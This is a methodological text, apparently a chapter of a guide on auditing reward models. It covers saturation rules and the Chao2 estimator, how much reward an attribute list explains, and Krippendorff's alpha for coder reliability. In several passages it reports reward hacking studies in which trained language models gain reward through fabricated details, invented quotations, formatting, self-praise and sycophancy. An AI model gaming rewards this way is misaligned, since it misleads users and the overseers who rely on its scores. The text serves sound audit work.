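With w = (3, 1), C = (1, 0) and λ = 1, the new weights are (0, 1), and the reward no longer depends on that direction. Combining several such edits raised average accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points across five reward models. This is stronger evidence that the directions affect the reward than a correlation would be. But *BiasReducer* starts with predefined attributes, such as length and confidence, and *SteerRM* starts with format, because a sparse autoencoder doesn't label its own features. Neither method would discover an attribute that its makers hadn't thought of.

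## How to tell whether the list is complete

An open search can find attributes that nobody thought of beforehand, but before ending it, the auditor needs a reason to think that few remain. Most researchers stop when the search no longer turns up new attributes. An auditor can also check how much of the reward the list explains, which may be only a small part even when the search finds nothing new.

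### From a finished theory to a count of codes

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced saturation in 1967 as part of grounded theory. They called a category saturated when further data no longer helped them "develop properties of the category". They analysed each interview before choosing the next, so saturation was a judgement about whether the theory was finished.

Most researchers who use the word "saturation" today are not building a theory. Hennink and Kaiser (2022) explain in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* that these researchers use it to argue that their sample was large enough, often without giving evidence. One review they cite covered 220 focus-group studies. Of these, 83% justified their sample size by saturation but gave only superficial accounts of how they had reached it.

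A rule based on counting at least lets readers check the claim. The simplest is to divide the codes found so far by the total at the end of the study, but this share reaches 100% in every study, however many codes the researchers missed. Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, use the codes from the first few interviews as the denominator instead:

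new information = new codes in the latest run / codes in the base

The base is the first four to six interviews, and a run is two or three consecutive interviews after that. The researcher moves the run forward one interview at a time and stops when new information falls to 5% or, in a stricter version, to zero.

Guest and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of real interviews. They drew 10,000 random samples from each set, applied the rule, and checked what share of the set's codes had appeared by the stopping point. The table gives the median shares, which varied slightly with base and run sizes.

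| Interviews | Codes in the full set | Found under the 5% rule | Found under the 0% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 African American men, on seeking health care | 93 | 78–83% | 87–90% |
| 48 mothers, on medical risk in pregnancy | 85 | 79–82% | 87–89% |
| 60 women at higher risk of HIV, in Kenya and South Africa | 55 | 62–71% | 69–76% |

The 5% rule therefore missed about a fifth of the codes in the two more uniform groups and about a third in the mixed one. It may do slightly better in practice, because a random sample could include the same interview twice, and a repeat adds no codes. But the full sets may have been incomplete too.

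Hennink and Kaiser reviewed 23 articles on how many interviews it takes to reach saturation. Excluding a few unusual cases, they found that it took 9 to 17 interviews or 4 to 8 focus groups, mostly in studies with similar participants and narrow research questions. An auditor can't use these numbers, because an interview can last an hour and cover dozens of questions, while a chatbot's answer may be one paragraph. The saturation rule still applies if the auditor replaces interviews with batches of answers.

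### Finding an attribute and understanding it

Researchers also distinguish between hearing about an issue and understanding it. Hennink and Kaiser describe an earlier study of 25 interviews in which nine were enough to find 91% of the codes, but it took 16 to 24 before further interviews stopped adding new aspects or nuances to those codes. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) gives similar guidelines of nine interviews to find the themes and 24 to understand what they mean.

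Auditors can also name an attribute before they understand it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search turned up triple spaces and invented quotations. Further tests then showed that triple spaces raised the reward only on some topics and that invented quotations were a special case of false detail. An auditor who stopped when the search produced no new attributes would have listed both but misunderstood them.

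### Twenty-five attributes found, about five missing

Suppose Ana and Ben, the two coders from the earlier example, read eight batches of 50 answers and count the new attributes in each.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attributes | 10 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first six batches give 24 attributes, and the last two add one. New information is 1/24, or 4.2%, so they can stop under the 5% rule. They would have stopped at the same point with the first four batches as the base (1/21, or 4.8%). Guest and colleagues also found that the size of the base made almost no difference.

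Ana and Ben then count how many batches each of the 25 attributes appeared in. Six appeared in only one batch, three in two, and 16 in three or more. Because so many appeared in only one batch, the list is probably missing others that didn't appear in any.

Ecologists have the same problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they failed to see. One of their estimators, Chao2, uses the number of species seen once and twice:

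estimated total = number found + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

Here m is the number of batches, Q₁ is the number of attributes that appeared in exactly one batch, and Q₂ is the number that appeared in exactly two. For Ana and Ben, the estimate is 25 + (7/8) × (36/6), or about 30, which leaves about five attributes unseen.

To see the reasoning behind Chao2, suppose all attributes are equally common and each appears in λ batches on average. The shares of attributes that appear in no batch, one batch and two batches are then roughly e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the share for one batch and dividing by twice the share for two batches gives e^(−λ), the unseen share. The factor (m − 1)/m corrects slightly for the limited number of batches. Real attributes are not equally common, which tends to make the true number of unseen ones larger than the estimate, so it is safer to treat Chao2 as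 a minimum.

The estimate is also rough. If one of the three attributes seen in two batches had turned up in a third, the estimated total would have been about 33. A coding mistake can also change the estimate, since an attribute Ben marks once by accident counts towards Q₁.

Hennink and Kaiser object to statistical formulas that predict the sample size for saturation, because many assume a random sample and require researchers to know in advance how common a theme is. Researchers can use Chao2 without knowing this, but it assumes that the batches are random samples from one source. Interviewers usually choose people for a reason, so their samples rarely meet this assumption. An auditor can meet it by shuffling the answers before dividing them into batches.

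The 5% rule and the estimate of five missing attributes are consistent. Finding 25 of an estimated 30 attributes is 83% coverage, about the best that Guest and colleagues' rule achieved on real interviews. The missing attributes are probably rare, so coders will find them slowly. The next batch should yield roughly Q₁/m, or 6/8 of a new attribute, and take each coder two and a half hours to read.

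### Why rare attributes matter more in an audit

In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) looked back at five studies with 30 to 70 interviews each. New codes kept appearing almost to the end, but 90% of all codes had appeared within the first 15 to 23 interviews. Of the later codes, 44% to 64% occurred in only one interview. The researchers suggest that finding 90% of the codes may be enough.

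Rarity is a poor reason to leave an attribute out of an audit, because training can make a rare attribute common. Suppose an invented quotation, which appeared in 1.6% of natural answers, adds one point of reward and the penalty strength β is 0.25. Under the formula for the ideal trained model, the odds of an invented quotation rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the share of answers containing one rises to about 47%. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal, but it raises the share too.

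Reading more answers is an expensive way to find rare attributes. One formula in Hennink and Kaiser's review gives the sample size needed to see a theme at least once:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − R)

P is the desired chance of seeing the attribute at least once, and R is the share of answers that have it. For a 95% chance of seeing an attribute that occurs in one answer in a thousand, the auditor needs to read about 3,000 random answers, which takes 150 hours at three minutes each. Reading answers chosen for unusually high rewards is probably a better use of that time, although Chao2 would not apply to them.

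### Which answers, and which reader

A claim of saturation applies only to the material reviewed. *Developing Clinical Leadership in Orthopedic Nursing*, a study that stopped after seven interviews in one hospital department, describes such claims as "contextual and bounded". An auditor could state these limits by reporting that the last 100 answers from six named language models, on a given set of questions, added no attributes.

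The choice of questions matters because a new topic can bring new attributes. In the one of Squire and colleagues' five studies that included patients with two unrelated conditions, the researchers had added 69% of the late codes during the analysis, compared with 18% to 27% in the others. An auditor who covers Python debugging, dream interpretation and workplace emails should therefore check saturation separately for each topic. The choice of language models also matters because a new model can bring new attributes.

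The result also depends on the coders. Squire and colleagues found that studies that relied heavily on codes written in advance reached saturation sooner. Coders who could use only those codes would never find a new one, so every study would look saturated from the start.

Even the number of attributes is partly the coder's choice. Suppose Ana and Ben decide that two of the attributes found only in batch 3 are the same. They now have 24 attributes, five of which appeared in only one batch, and the Chao2 estimate falls from 30 to about 28, although the answers and the reward model haven't changed. They should therefore settle their definitions before they count. Díaz and colleagues found two studies whose researchers say they measured agreement between coders after reaching saturation. If the coders had disagreed so badly that codes had to be split or merged, the researchers would have needed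 to start the count again.

Braun and Clarke raise a more basic objection to saturation, which is that if themes come from interpretation, there is no fixed set of them to find. Further reading can always lead to a new interpretation, and researchers can't decide entirely in advance when to stop. Braun and Clarke accept saturation for approaches that treat themes as things to discover, but not for their own reflexive approach.

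Much of this objection holds for an audit. A count of missing attributes makes sense only relative to one way of dividing answers into attributes, as the merged pair showed. But the reward model gives an answer the same score however the coder interprets it. Counting new attributes can help an auditor decide when to stop reading, but it can't show how much of the reward the list covers.

### A language model that repeats itself

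A language model can propose hundreds of attributes in an afternoon. If the last hundred all reword earlier ones, the list may look complete but still lack attributes that the model failed to generate.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when measuring how ambiguous a policy is in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They show raters invented cases, ask whether the policy permits or prohibits each one, and measure how much the raters disagree. In the automated version, language models write the cases and act as the raters. They point out that repeated prompting produces less and less variety, so they suggest that researchers stop adding cases and raters once the scores settle.

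To see how quickly that happened, they scored a group of policies with 60 cases and 30 simulated raters. They then drew smaller sets of cases and raters at random, 100 times for each size, and compared the resulting rankings with the full ranking. The rankings became very similar to the full ranking well before the sets reached full size.

Some of that similarity was inevitable, since a set of 50 cases drawn from 60 contains most of the same cases. If the model never generated a certain kind of case, every smaller set would lack it too, and the rankings would still stabilize. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows stability within the cases and raters they had generated, not what generating more could add. An auditor who splits one model's proposals in half and finds the same attributes in both halves has learned just as little about which attributes the model failed to propose.

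Changing how the model searches is more useful than asking it for more criteria of the same kinds. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a language model write criteria for grading reports on business deals. They tested it on four tasks, each with 58 to 73 criteria that legal experts had already written and the model didn't see. Having the model go through the documents in a new way, such as taking the contract one provision at a time or following each person or company across documents, raised the share of expert criteria it found by 6 to 10 percentage points. Asking for more criteria of the same kinds added at most 1.5 points.

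An auditor could look for missing attributes by asking separately about an answer's claims, tone, layout and omissions. If several new kinds of search like these add nothing, that is better evidence that the list is complete than the weak evidence from more proposals of the same kind adding nothing.

A search can also find an attribute and then rank it too low to keep. For each task, Karkehabadi and colleagues' program produced 336 to 478 criteria, which covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. It then ranked them without access to the experts' list. The table compares the top-ranked criteria with those a program could have chosen by looking at the experts' list.

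| Criteria kept | Covered by the program's ranking | Covered when choosing with the experts' list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The ranking favoured criteria that resembled many others, which put repetitions near the top and unusual criteria near the bottom. The exact percentages are uncertain because the same model wrote the criteria and matched them to the experts', and no person checked the matches. Still, a few bad matches could not explain a gap of more than 50 points at 60 criteria.

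Searches for attributes have similar filters. For example, Inverse Constitutional AI drops principles that apply to few pairs. An auditor should therefore judge whether the final list is complete, and save the rejected proposals in case the reward turns out to depend on something not on the list.

### How much of the reward the list explains

The auditor can also remove every listed attribute from high-scoring answers and measure how far their scores fall. If the scores barely fall, the reward model must be responding mostly to something else. That could be real quality, so the auditor needs some way to separate quality from attributes missing from the list.

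Wang, Du and colleagues carried out a test of this kind in their study of language models trained against Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models. To estimate quality, they averaged the scores of two larger reward models. Putting both scores on the same scale, they defined the excess as follows:

excess reward = gain in reward − gain in estimated quality

By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in reward was excess.

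To find out what besides quality affected the reward, the researchers collected 228 pairs of answers with nearly equal quality scores but very different rewards. In 120 of the pairs, a language model had answered the same prompt at the beginning and end of training. The other 108 came from sampling 256 answers to each prompt before this training began. The researchers matched the pairs on quality because an earlier attempt without matching had mostly found differences in quality.

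A language model then listed the features that one answer in each pair had and the other lacked. This gave 2,369 descriptions, which a program sorted into 25 clusters. The number 25 came from comparing five cluster counts between 10 and 30, so it isn't a count of the attributes that exist. The features in five clusters appeared mainly in the higher-reward answers: structured formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources, and disclaimers.

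The researchers next wrote their eight automatic edits, which remove formatting, repeated sentences, restatements of the prompt, stock phrases, self-praise, closing summaries, disclaimers and resource lists. To estimate how much of the excess reward these eight features explained together, they applied the edits one after another and measured how much of it disappeared.

The edits hardly changed the length of the answers, so the researchers estimated the contribution of length separately. They measured how excess reward varied with length among answers to the same prompt from repeated training runs, then combined this with how much the answers grew during training. When the Qwen language model trained against the Llama-based reward model, for example, its answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens, and length accounted for an estimated 30% of the excess reward.

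| Language model | Reward model | Explained by the eight edits | Associated with length | Total at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 30% | 22% | 52% |
| Llama | Qwen | 12% | 14% | 26% |
| Llama | Llama | 9% | 22% | 31% |
| Qwen | Llama | 6% | 30% | 36% |

The totals are upper limits because length and formatting overlap. Even so, roughly half to three quarters of the excess reward remains unexplained, although the researchers started from differences between actual answers and looked for anything that might account for it.

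Adding up the effects of single edits instead would be wrong. In the first row, formatting alone accounted for 35% of the excess, more than all eight edits did together. Closing summaries lowered the total because they raised the quality score more than the reward model's score.

Missing attributes account for only part of the unexplained reward. An edit can understate the effect of its attribute. For example, removing bullet points leaves the same well-organised content. Some attributes may matter only in combination, and some of the reward may be error that no short description would capture.

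A list that explained all the excess could still be incomplete, because the result depends on the prompts. Few training prompts were about things that don't exist, so invented details could hardly affect the average. Neither the 25 clusters nor the eight edits had pointed to the fabrication described earlier. Wang, Du and colleagues found it only because they suspected it and wrote 300 questions about imaginary things with names built from random syllables, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014".

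The researchers also tested sycophancy with 300 factual questions. They asked each one on its own and in three versions where the user suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, or doubted the right one. Answers that followed a wrong suggestion got about the same reward as other answers, but their quality scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. An auditor who lists only attributes that raise the reward would leave sycophancy out, even though a good reward model would penalise it. However, training did not make the language models noticeably more sycophantic, so leaving out sycophancy may matter less than leaving out fabrication.

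The quality score has its own biases. One of the two models used to produce it is a Skywork V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the release in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found rewards for triple spaces and invented quotations. If the reward model under test shares such a bias, the bias raises both scores, and the excess shows only part of its effect or none. Human ratings of a sample of answers would help catch these shared biases.

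### Where a complete search is possible

Christian and colleagues could score every possible answer only because each was a single token. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows more than 65 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, they used a search that swaps one token at a time to raise or lower the reward. This search can find answers with extremely high or low rewards, but it can't rule out others.

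The one-token search was complete for only one prompt at a time. Changing "greatest thing ever" to "worst thing ever" in the prompt tended to make the reward models favour negative words instead of positive ones. A few answers scored well with both prompts, including "depends" and "sonder", a recently invented word for realising that every stranger's life is as complex as one's own.

Christian and colleagues had every score, but that didn't give them every attribute. They compared the scores with published data on how often people use each word, and found that common words scored higher in eight of the ten reward models on the "greatest" prompt. The pattern remained in five models after they allowed for how positive each word was. A reader looking through the top and bottom of the ranking would have been unlikely to notice this pattern, and the researchers found it because they thought to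 test word frequency.

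## How to tell whether an attribute can be detected consistently

Word frequency is an easy attribute to test because a program can look it up and get the same result every time. For most attributes, a person or a language model has to decide whether an answer has them.

The simplest measure of whether coders are consistent is percentage agreement, the share of answers that two coders label the same way. It is nearly useless for a rare attribute. For example, invented quotations appeared in only 1.6% of Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's natural answers, so a coder who always said "no" without reading the answers would agree with a perfect coder 98.4% of the time.

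### From disagreement to alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between coders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − Do/De

Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 new answers for "unsupported appeal to authority". They both say yes to 8 answers, both say no to 84, and disagree about 8. The observed disagreement, Do, is 8/100, or 0.08.

To get the expected disagreement, De, imagine writing all 200 labels on slips of paper, mixing them in a hat and drawing two. The hat holds 24 yeses (two for each joint yes and one for each disagreement) and 176 noes. The chance that the two slips differ is

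De = 2 × 24 × 176 / (200 × 199) = 0.212

so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.212, or about 0.62. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a shorter formula for two coders and yes/no labels, which leads to the same result:

alpha = 1 − (number of labels − 1) × disagreements / (yeses × noes)

Ana and Ben then label the same answers for "unhedged certainty", which is much more common.

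| | Appeal to authority | Unhedged certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 8 | 46 |
| Both say no | 84 | 46 |
| They disagree | 8 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Expected disagreement | 0.212 | 0.503 |
| Alpha | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Alpha is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than randomly drawn labels would. A coder who always says no would get an alpha of about zero.

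### What alpha adds to Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance, but it uses each coder's own rate of saying yes. For the same number of disagreements, kappa is therefore higher when one coder is consistently more lenient than the other. González-Prieto and colleagues give an example in which two coders decided which of 15 studies to include in a review. One chose four, and the other chose the same four plus five more. Percentage agreement was 66.7%, kappa was 0.39 and alpha was 0.34. If one coder had chosen three of the five disputed studies and the other had chosen the remaining two, alpha would still have been 0.34, but kappa would have fallen to 0.32.

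Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a fault, because a consistent difference in standards is evidence of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, are less critical of kappa. They argue that it describes the two people who coded the data, while alpha describes coders in general, and that the two figures are usually close. They recommend measures like alpha for assessing reliability. That suits an audit, since other people will need to apply the same codebook to the next reward model.

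Alpha is also more flexible than kappa, which in its original form needs exactly two coders, a label from both on every item, and categories with no order. Later versions of kappa handle more coders or partial disagreements, but alpha covers all these cases with one formula. Do becomes the average squared difference between labels on the same answer, and De becomes the average squared difference between any two labels in the whole set. For yes/no labels, the difference is either 0 or 1.

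If three coders label an answer yes, yes and no, two of the three pairs of labels disagree. Alpha weights each answer by the number of labels it received, so not every coder has to label every answer. An answer with only one label doesn't count towards alpha, because there is no other label to compare it with.

For ordered grades, the difference between two grades is the number of labels in the grades between them, plus half the labels in each of the two grades. Suppose coders grade flattery as absent 60 times, weak 30 times and dominant 10 times. The difference is 30 + 15 = 45 between absent and weak, 15 + 5 = 20 between weak and dominant, and 30 + 30 + 5 = 65 between absent and dominant. The differences are then squared, so a disagreement between absent and dominant counts about ten times as much as one between weak and dominant.

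Alpha can change a lot depending on whether it treats ratings as ordered. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people read 40 newspaper articles and rated how likely each one made a political challenger's victory seem, on a four-point scale. When people disagreed, their ratings were usually only one step apart. Alpha was 0.76 when the ratings were treated as ordered and 0.48 when every disagreement counted the same, so a report should state which version it used.

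Coders may also give one passage several codes. *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff's guide to the measures in a coding program, compares the two sets of codes by counting those that only one coder used. If Ana marks a sentence for both authority and certainty and Ben marks it only for authority, one of the three codes they assigned is unmatched. An audit that labels each attribute separately as present or absent doesn't need this measure.

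### Why rare attributes score low

Artstein and Poesio show that, for a rare attribute, alpha is roughly the share of the answers marked by one coder that the other also marked. If Ana and Ben's disagreements were evenly split, each marked 12 answers for appeals to authority, and eight of those were the same. The share is therefore 0.67, close to the alpha of 0.62, and the 84 answers that neither marked hardly affect alpha.

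Coders get a lower alpha on a rarer attribute, even if they are just as good at detecting it. In the table below, each of two coders marks 90% of the answers that have the attribute (their sensitivity) and leaves unmarked 98% of the answers that lack it (their specificity). They make their mistakes independently.

| Answers that have the attribute | Percentage agreement | Alpha | Marked answers that really have it |
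|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 0.78 | 98% |
| 12% | 94.4% | 0.74 | 86% |
| 5% | 95.4% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 2% | 95.8% | 0.42 | 48% |

A reliability measure can fall while agreement rises, which many researchers find strange. Artstein and Poesio argue that the low values are justified, because reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and when almost every answer is "no", coders can agree without doing so. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) discuss the effect for kappa in *The Kappa Statistic*, and *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports growing complaints since 2013 about such "paradoxes" in both kappa and alpha.

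The last column of the table supports them, at least for audits. When only 2% of answers have the attribute, more than half of the marked answers don't have it, because even a small error rate produces many false marks among the other 98%. An auditor who compared the rewards of marked and unmarked answers would mostly be comparing answers that lack the attribute with each other, and the 95.8% agreement wouldn't reveal this.

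A low alpha can also result from too little evidence. The abstract of *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* notes that when labels hardly vary, reliability data may contain little information about how reliable the coding is. As a rule of thumb, the sample should be large enough for each category to produce five agreements by chance. If a share p of answers has the attribute, two coders will both say yes by chance about p² of the time, so they need about 5/p² answers. That is about 350 answers for an attribute in 12% of them, but about 19,500 for one in 1.6%, which would take each coder 975 hours at three minutes an answer.

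A more practical sample mixes random answers with answers that a keyword search or a language model has flagged as likely to have the attribute. Its alpha applies only to that mixture and will usually be higher than the alpha for natural answers. The flagged answers may also be the obvious cases. An auditor should use the random part of the sample to measure how often coders mark the attribute as present when it is absent, because that error matters most when the attribute is rare.

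### Thresholds of 0.800 and 0.667

ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* summarises Krippendorff's 2019 advice that coders should aim for an alpha of 1, can usually treat 0.800 or more as reliable, and should reject anything below 0.667. Researchers commonly draw only tentative conclusions from values in between.

The thresholds are much higher than zero because doing better than chance is a very low bar. Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers need to know whether the labels are close enough to perfect for the conclusions they want to draw. How close is enough depends on what is at stake, so ATLAS.ti recommends a stricter threshold when a mistake could endanger someone's life.

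The exact thresholds are weakly justified, and Artstein and Poesio describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art". They report that Krippendorff originally proposed the 0.67 limit very tentatively, and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". A textbook they cite found that everyone would accept 0.90, most people would accept 0.80 in most situations, and there was no consensus below that. Medical researchers often use a scale by Landis and Koch, on which Ana and Ben's 0.62 for appeals to authority counts as "substantial" agreement, even though it falls below Krippendorff's 0.67 limit.

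An alpha of 0.800 means that coders disagreed one fifth as much as they would by chance. ATLAS.ti's explanation, that 80% of the data are coded better than chance, is misleading because alpha isn't a share of the answers.

### One alpha for each attribute

Auditors should calculate alpha separately for each attribute, because a combined figure can hide an unreliable one. Krippendorff (2004), in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data*, combines categories by adding up their observed and expected disagreements, and notes that a reliable category can then make up for an unreliable one. Suppose coders get these results for two attributes.

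| | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet points | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Condescension | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Both together | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The combined 0.85 passes the 0.800 threshold, although the coders can't reliably identify condescension. In real studies, agreement can differ even more between attributes. Artstein and Poesio describe a study by Core and Allen in which coders labelled what people were doing with each utterance in a conversation. Agreement, on a measure closely related to alpha, was 0.76 for answering, 0.42 for agreeing and 0.15 for committing to a future action.

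Each alpha also needs an interval, since a different sample would give a different value. There is no simple exact formula for this interval, so Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping. Their program repeatedly resamples the pairs of labels, recalculates alpha each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. For the newspaper articles, alpha was estimated at 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also estimated a 1.25% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70, and a 95% chance that it was below 0.80.

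Intervals are much wider for rare attributes. Using a large-sample approximation, Ana and Ben get an interval of about 0.38 to 0.86 for appeals to authority and 0.73 to 0.95 for certainty. With 100 answers, they can't tell whether their coding of appeals to authority is poor or good. Coding 400 answers would roughly halve the width of both intervals.

The interval covers only chance differences between samples, not the effect of reusing answers, so Ana and Ben should still calculate alpha on answers they didn't use to revise the codebook. Artstein and Poesio summarise Krippendorff's stricter requirements, which include written instructions fixed in advance and at least three coders working independently. A third coder makes it less likely that everyone shares the same odd reading of the instructions. Artstein and Poesio also warn against testing the instructions on only one kind of text,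 because each kind has its own difficult cases. An entry for appeals to authority that works well on household advice might fail on medical questions, where almost every answer mentions a doctor.

### How detection errors shrink an effect

In an audit of natural answers, detection errors that are unrelated to the reward make the average difference in reward between answers with and without the attribute look smaller than it is.

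Some of the marked answers don't have the attribute. If a share PPV (positive predictive value) of them do, the marked answers score on average PPV × g above answers that lack the attribute. The detector also misses some answers. If a share NPV (negative predictive value) of the unmarked answers really lack the attribute, the missed ones raise the unmarked average by (1 − NPV) × g. Subtracting gives

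observed gap = g × (PPV + NPV − 1)

If 120 of 1,000 answers have the attribute, a detector with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.96 correctly marks 84 answers and wrongly marks 35.2 on average, so PPV is 84/119.2, or 0.70. About 881 answers are left unmarked, and 36 of them have the attribute, so NPV is 0.96. A true gap of 0.50 points between answers with and without the attribute then appears as about 0.33. If only 1.6% of answers had the attribute, the same gap would appear as 0.11.

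Collecting more answers doesn't fix this. It makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate settles on 0.33 instead of 0.50.

If two coders independently make errors at the same rates, alpha is connected to this shrinkage:

alpha ≈ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

For the detector above, both factors are about 0.66, so alpha is about 0.44. The factors are nearly equal whenever the number of answers coders mark is close to the number that actually have the attribute. In that case, the observed gap is roughly the true gap times the square root of alpha.

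| Alpha | Share of the true gap that remains | A true gap of 0.50 appears as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 95% | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 89% | 0.45 |
| 0.667 | 82% | 0.41 |
| 0.44 | 66% | 0.33 |

By this measure, an alpha of 0.667 is tolerable if the auditor only wants to know whether a large effect exists, but it is less acceptable for ranking attributes. If lists add 0.40 points and a program detects them perfectly, they will rank above condescension, which adds 0.50 points but is measured as adding only 0.33. A developer might then fix the smaller problem first.

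In a regression with several attributes, some of the missing effect can also appear in another attribute's coefficient. Suppose long answers are more often condescending. Word count measures length exactly, but the detector misses some of the condescension, so the coefficient for length will include part of condescension's effect.

An auditor who knows PPV and NPV from a hand-checked random sample can correct the observed gap by dividing it by (PPV + NPV − 1). This enlarges the margin of error as well as the estimate, and it works only if the mistakes are unrelated to the reward.

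That assumption can easily fail. A detector for appeals to authority might wrongly mark answers that merely sound polished. If those answers score a point higher than the rest and make up 30% of the marked ones, the auditor will find a gap of about 0.30 even if appeals to authority have no effect. Artstein and Poesio describe a similar problem in simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, where machine learning models could learn well from labels with many random errors but did worse when the errors followed a pattern, even if agreement was high. An auditor should therefore read the disagreements and check whether they are concentrated among high-scoring answers.

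### Five authors and 120 answers

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published example of such a check for reward-related attributes. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. The researchers trained a small language model on scores from a judge and added a bonus whenever an answer contained a planted shortcut, such as self-praise. They used the rise in the bonus and a set of text-matching rules to find when in training the model began to exploit each shortcut.

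Five of the paper's authors graded 120 answers to check whether people could recognise the shortcuts consistently. The answers came from four training runs. The shortcut was self-praise in two runs, a favoured word in one, and a three-part format in the other. Each run supplied ten answers from before the shortcut took hold, ten from around that point, and ten from afterwards.

The authors practised on separate examples, then graded each shortcut as absent, weak or dominant. They saw the prompt, the answer, the type of task and the definition of the shortcut, but not the reward, the stage of training or one another's grades.

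Alpha for the ordered grades was 0.897. Pairs of authors gave the same grade 85.1% of the time on average, and all five authors agreed on 85 of the 120 answers. On 34 of the other 35 answers, they disagreed only between neighbouring grades.

This is good evidence that people who know the definitions well can apply them consistently without being influenced by the scores, but weaker evidence that anyone else could. Krippendorff warns that coders who are close acquaintances or have an interest in a study's outcome may agree more than other people would. The figure also has no interval, and it combines all four runs, so one shortcut may have been much harder to recognise than the others.

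An auditor usually needs to know only whether an attribute is present, but for 17 of the 120 answers, the authors disagreed about whether the shortcut was there. Sampling evenly across the stages of training probably also made the shortcuts more common than they would be in ordinary answers, which tends to raise alpha. And alpha measures agreement among the authors' own grades, so it doesn't show that the text-matching rules would have marked the same answers.

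### Repeated runs of one model

Krippendorff distinguishes three properties of labeling. Stability means that the same coder gives the same labels again, replicability means that different coders working independently from the same instructions give the same labels, and accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard. Replicability is stronger evidence than stability because it also covers differences in how people read the instructions. If an auditor uses a language model as the detector, running it five times and reporting alpha between the runs isn't enough, because this measures only stability.

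Repeated runs measure only stability. A language model that mistakes "Ask a pharmacist" for an unsupported appeal to authority, as Ana did before she and Ben revised their codebook, will probably do so in every run. If the model's settings remove all randomness from its output, alpha between runs may be 1 no matter how badly it applies the codebook.

Stability is still worth checking, because a detector that labels the same example differently each time can't consistently match anyone else's labels. Rewording the instructions or changing the order of the examples makes the test harder, but the labels still come from the same model. The auditor also needs labels from people who worked independently of the model, and can compare different models, though they may share mistakes.

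### When edited answers still need a detector

A counterfactual audit avoids the problem for some attributes, because the auditor knows which version of each answer was edited. For example, a program can insert triple spaces or delete the exact phrase "Hope this helps!", and nobody has to judge whether the edit worked.

Most edits come from a language model, which may fail to add the attribute, and some original answers may already have it. If the edit changes nothing else that matters and the attribute's effect is similar across answers, the result is

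observed bias strength = true effect × (share of edited answers with the attribute − share of originals with it)

Suppose 90% of the edited answers have the attribute but so do 30% of the originals. A true effect of 0.50 then appears as 0.30. The auditor needs a reliable detector to estimate those shares, or to drop the pairs in which the edit didn't change whether the attribute was present.

The auditor also needs an accurate detector to measure how common the attribute is in natural answers and whether training makes it more common. With the detector from the earlier example, an attribute in 1.6% of answers would appear to be in 5.1%, because most of the answers it marked would not have the attribute. If training doubled the true rate to 3.2%, the measured rate would rise only to 6.1%, which an auditor could easily dismiss as a small change.

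## Whether different makers arrive at the same list, and what the difference costs

Alpha measures agreement only between coders who use the same list. If Ana's list includes "unsupported appeal to authority" and Ben's doesn't, they have no pairs of labels for that attribute, so alpha can't show the difference between their lists. A team could reach an alpha of 0.95 on every attribute it listed and still have left out the one that raises the reward most.

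*A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis* (Chen, Lotsos and colleagues, 2024) argues that reliability measures don't suit open coding, because it aims to collect as many ideas as possible.

### One model in both roles

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research* (2026), three medical students coded a one-hour focus group in which four other students discussed a program that simulates clinical cases. They first worked separately, then agreed on 49 codes. GPT-4o applied their codebook to the transcript and, as a separate task, wrote its own list of codes.

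GPT-4o applied the human codebook fairly well. It agreed with the human coders on 96% of decisions, and the mean Cohen's kappa across the codes was 0.71. Most codes were absent from most passages, which inflates the agreement rate. GPT-4o applied a code 151 times, and the human coders had applied the same code in 94 of those cases (62%).

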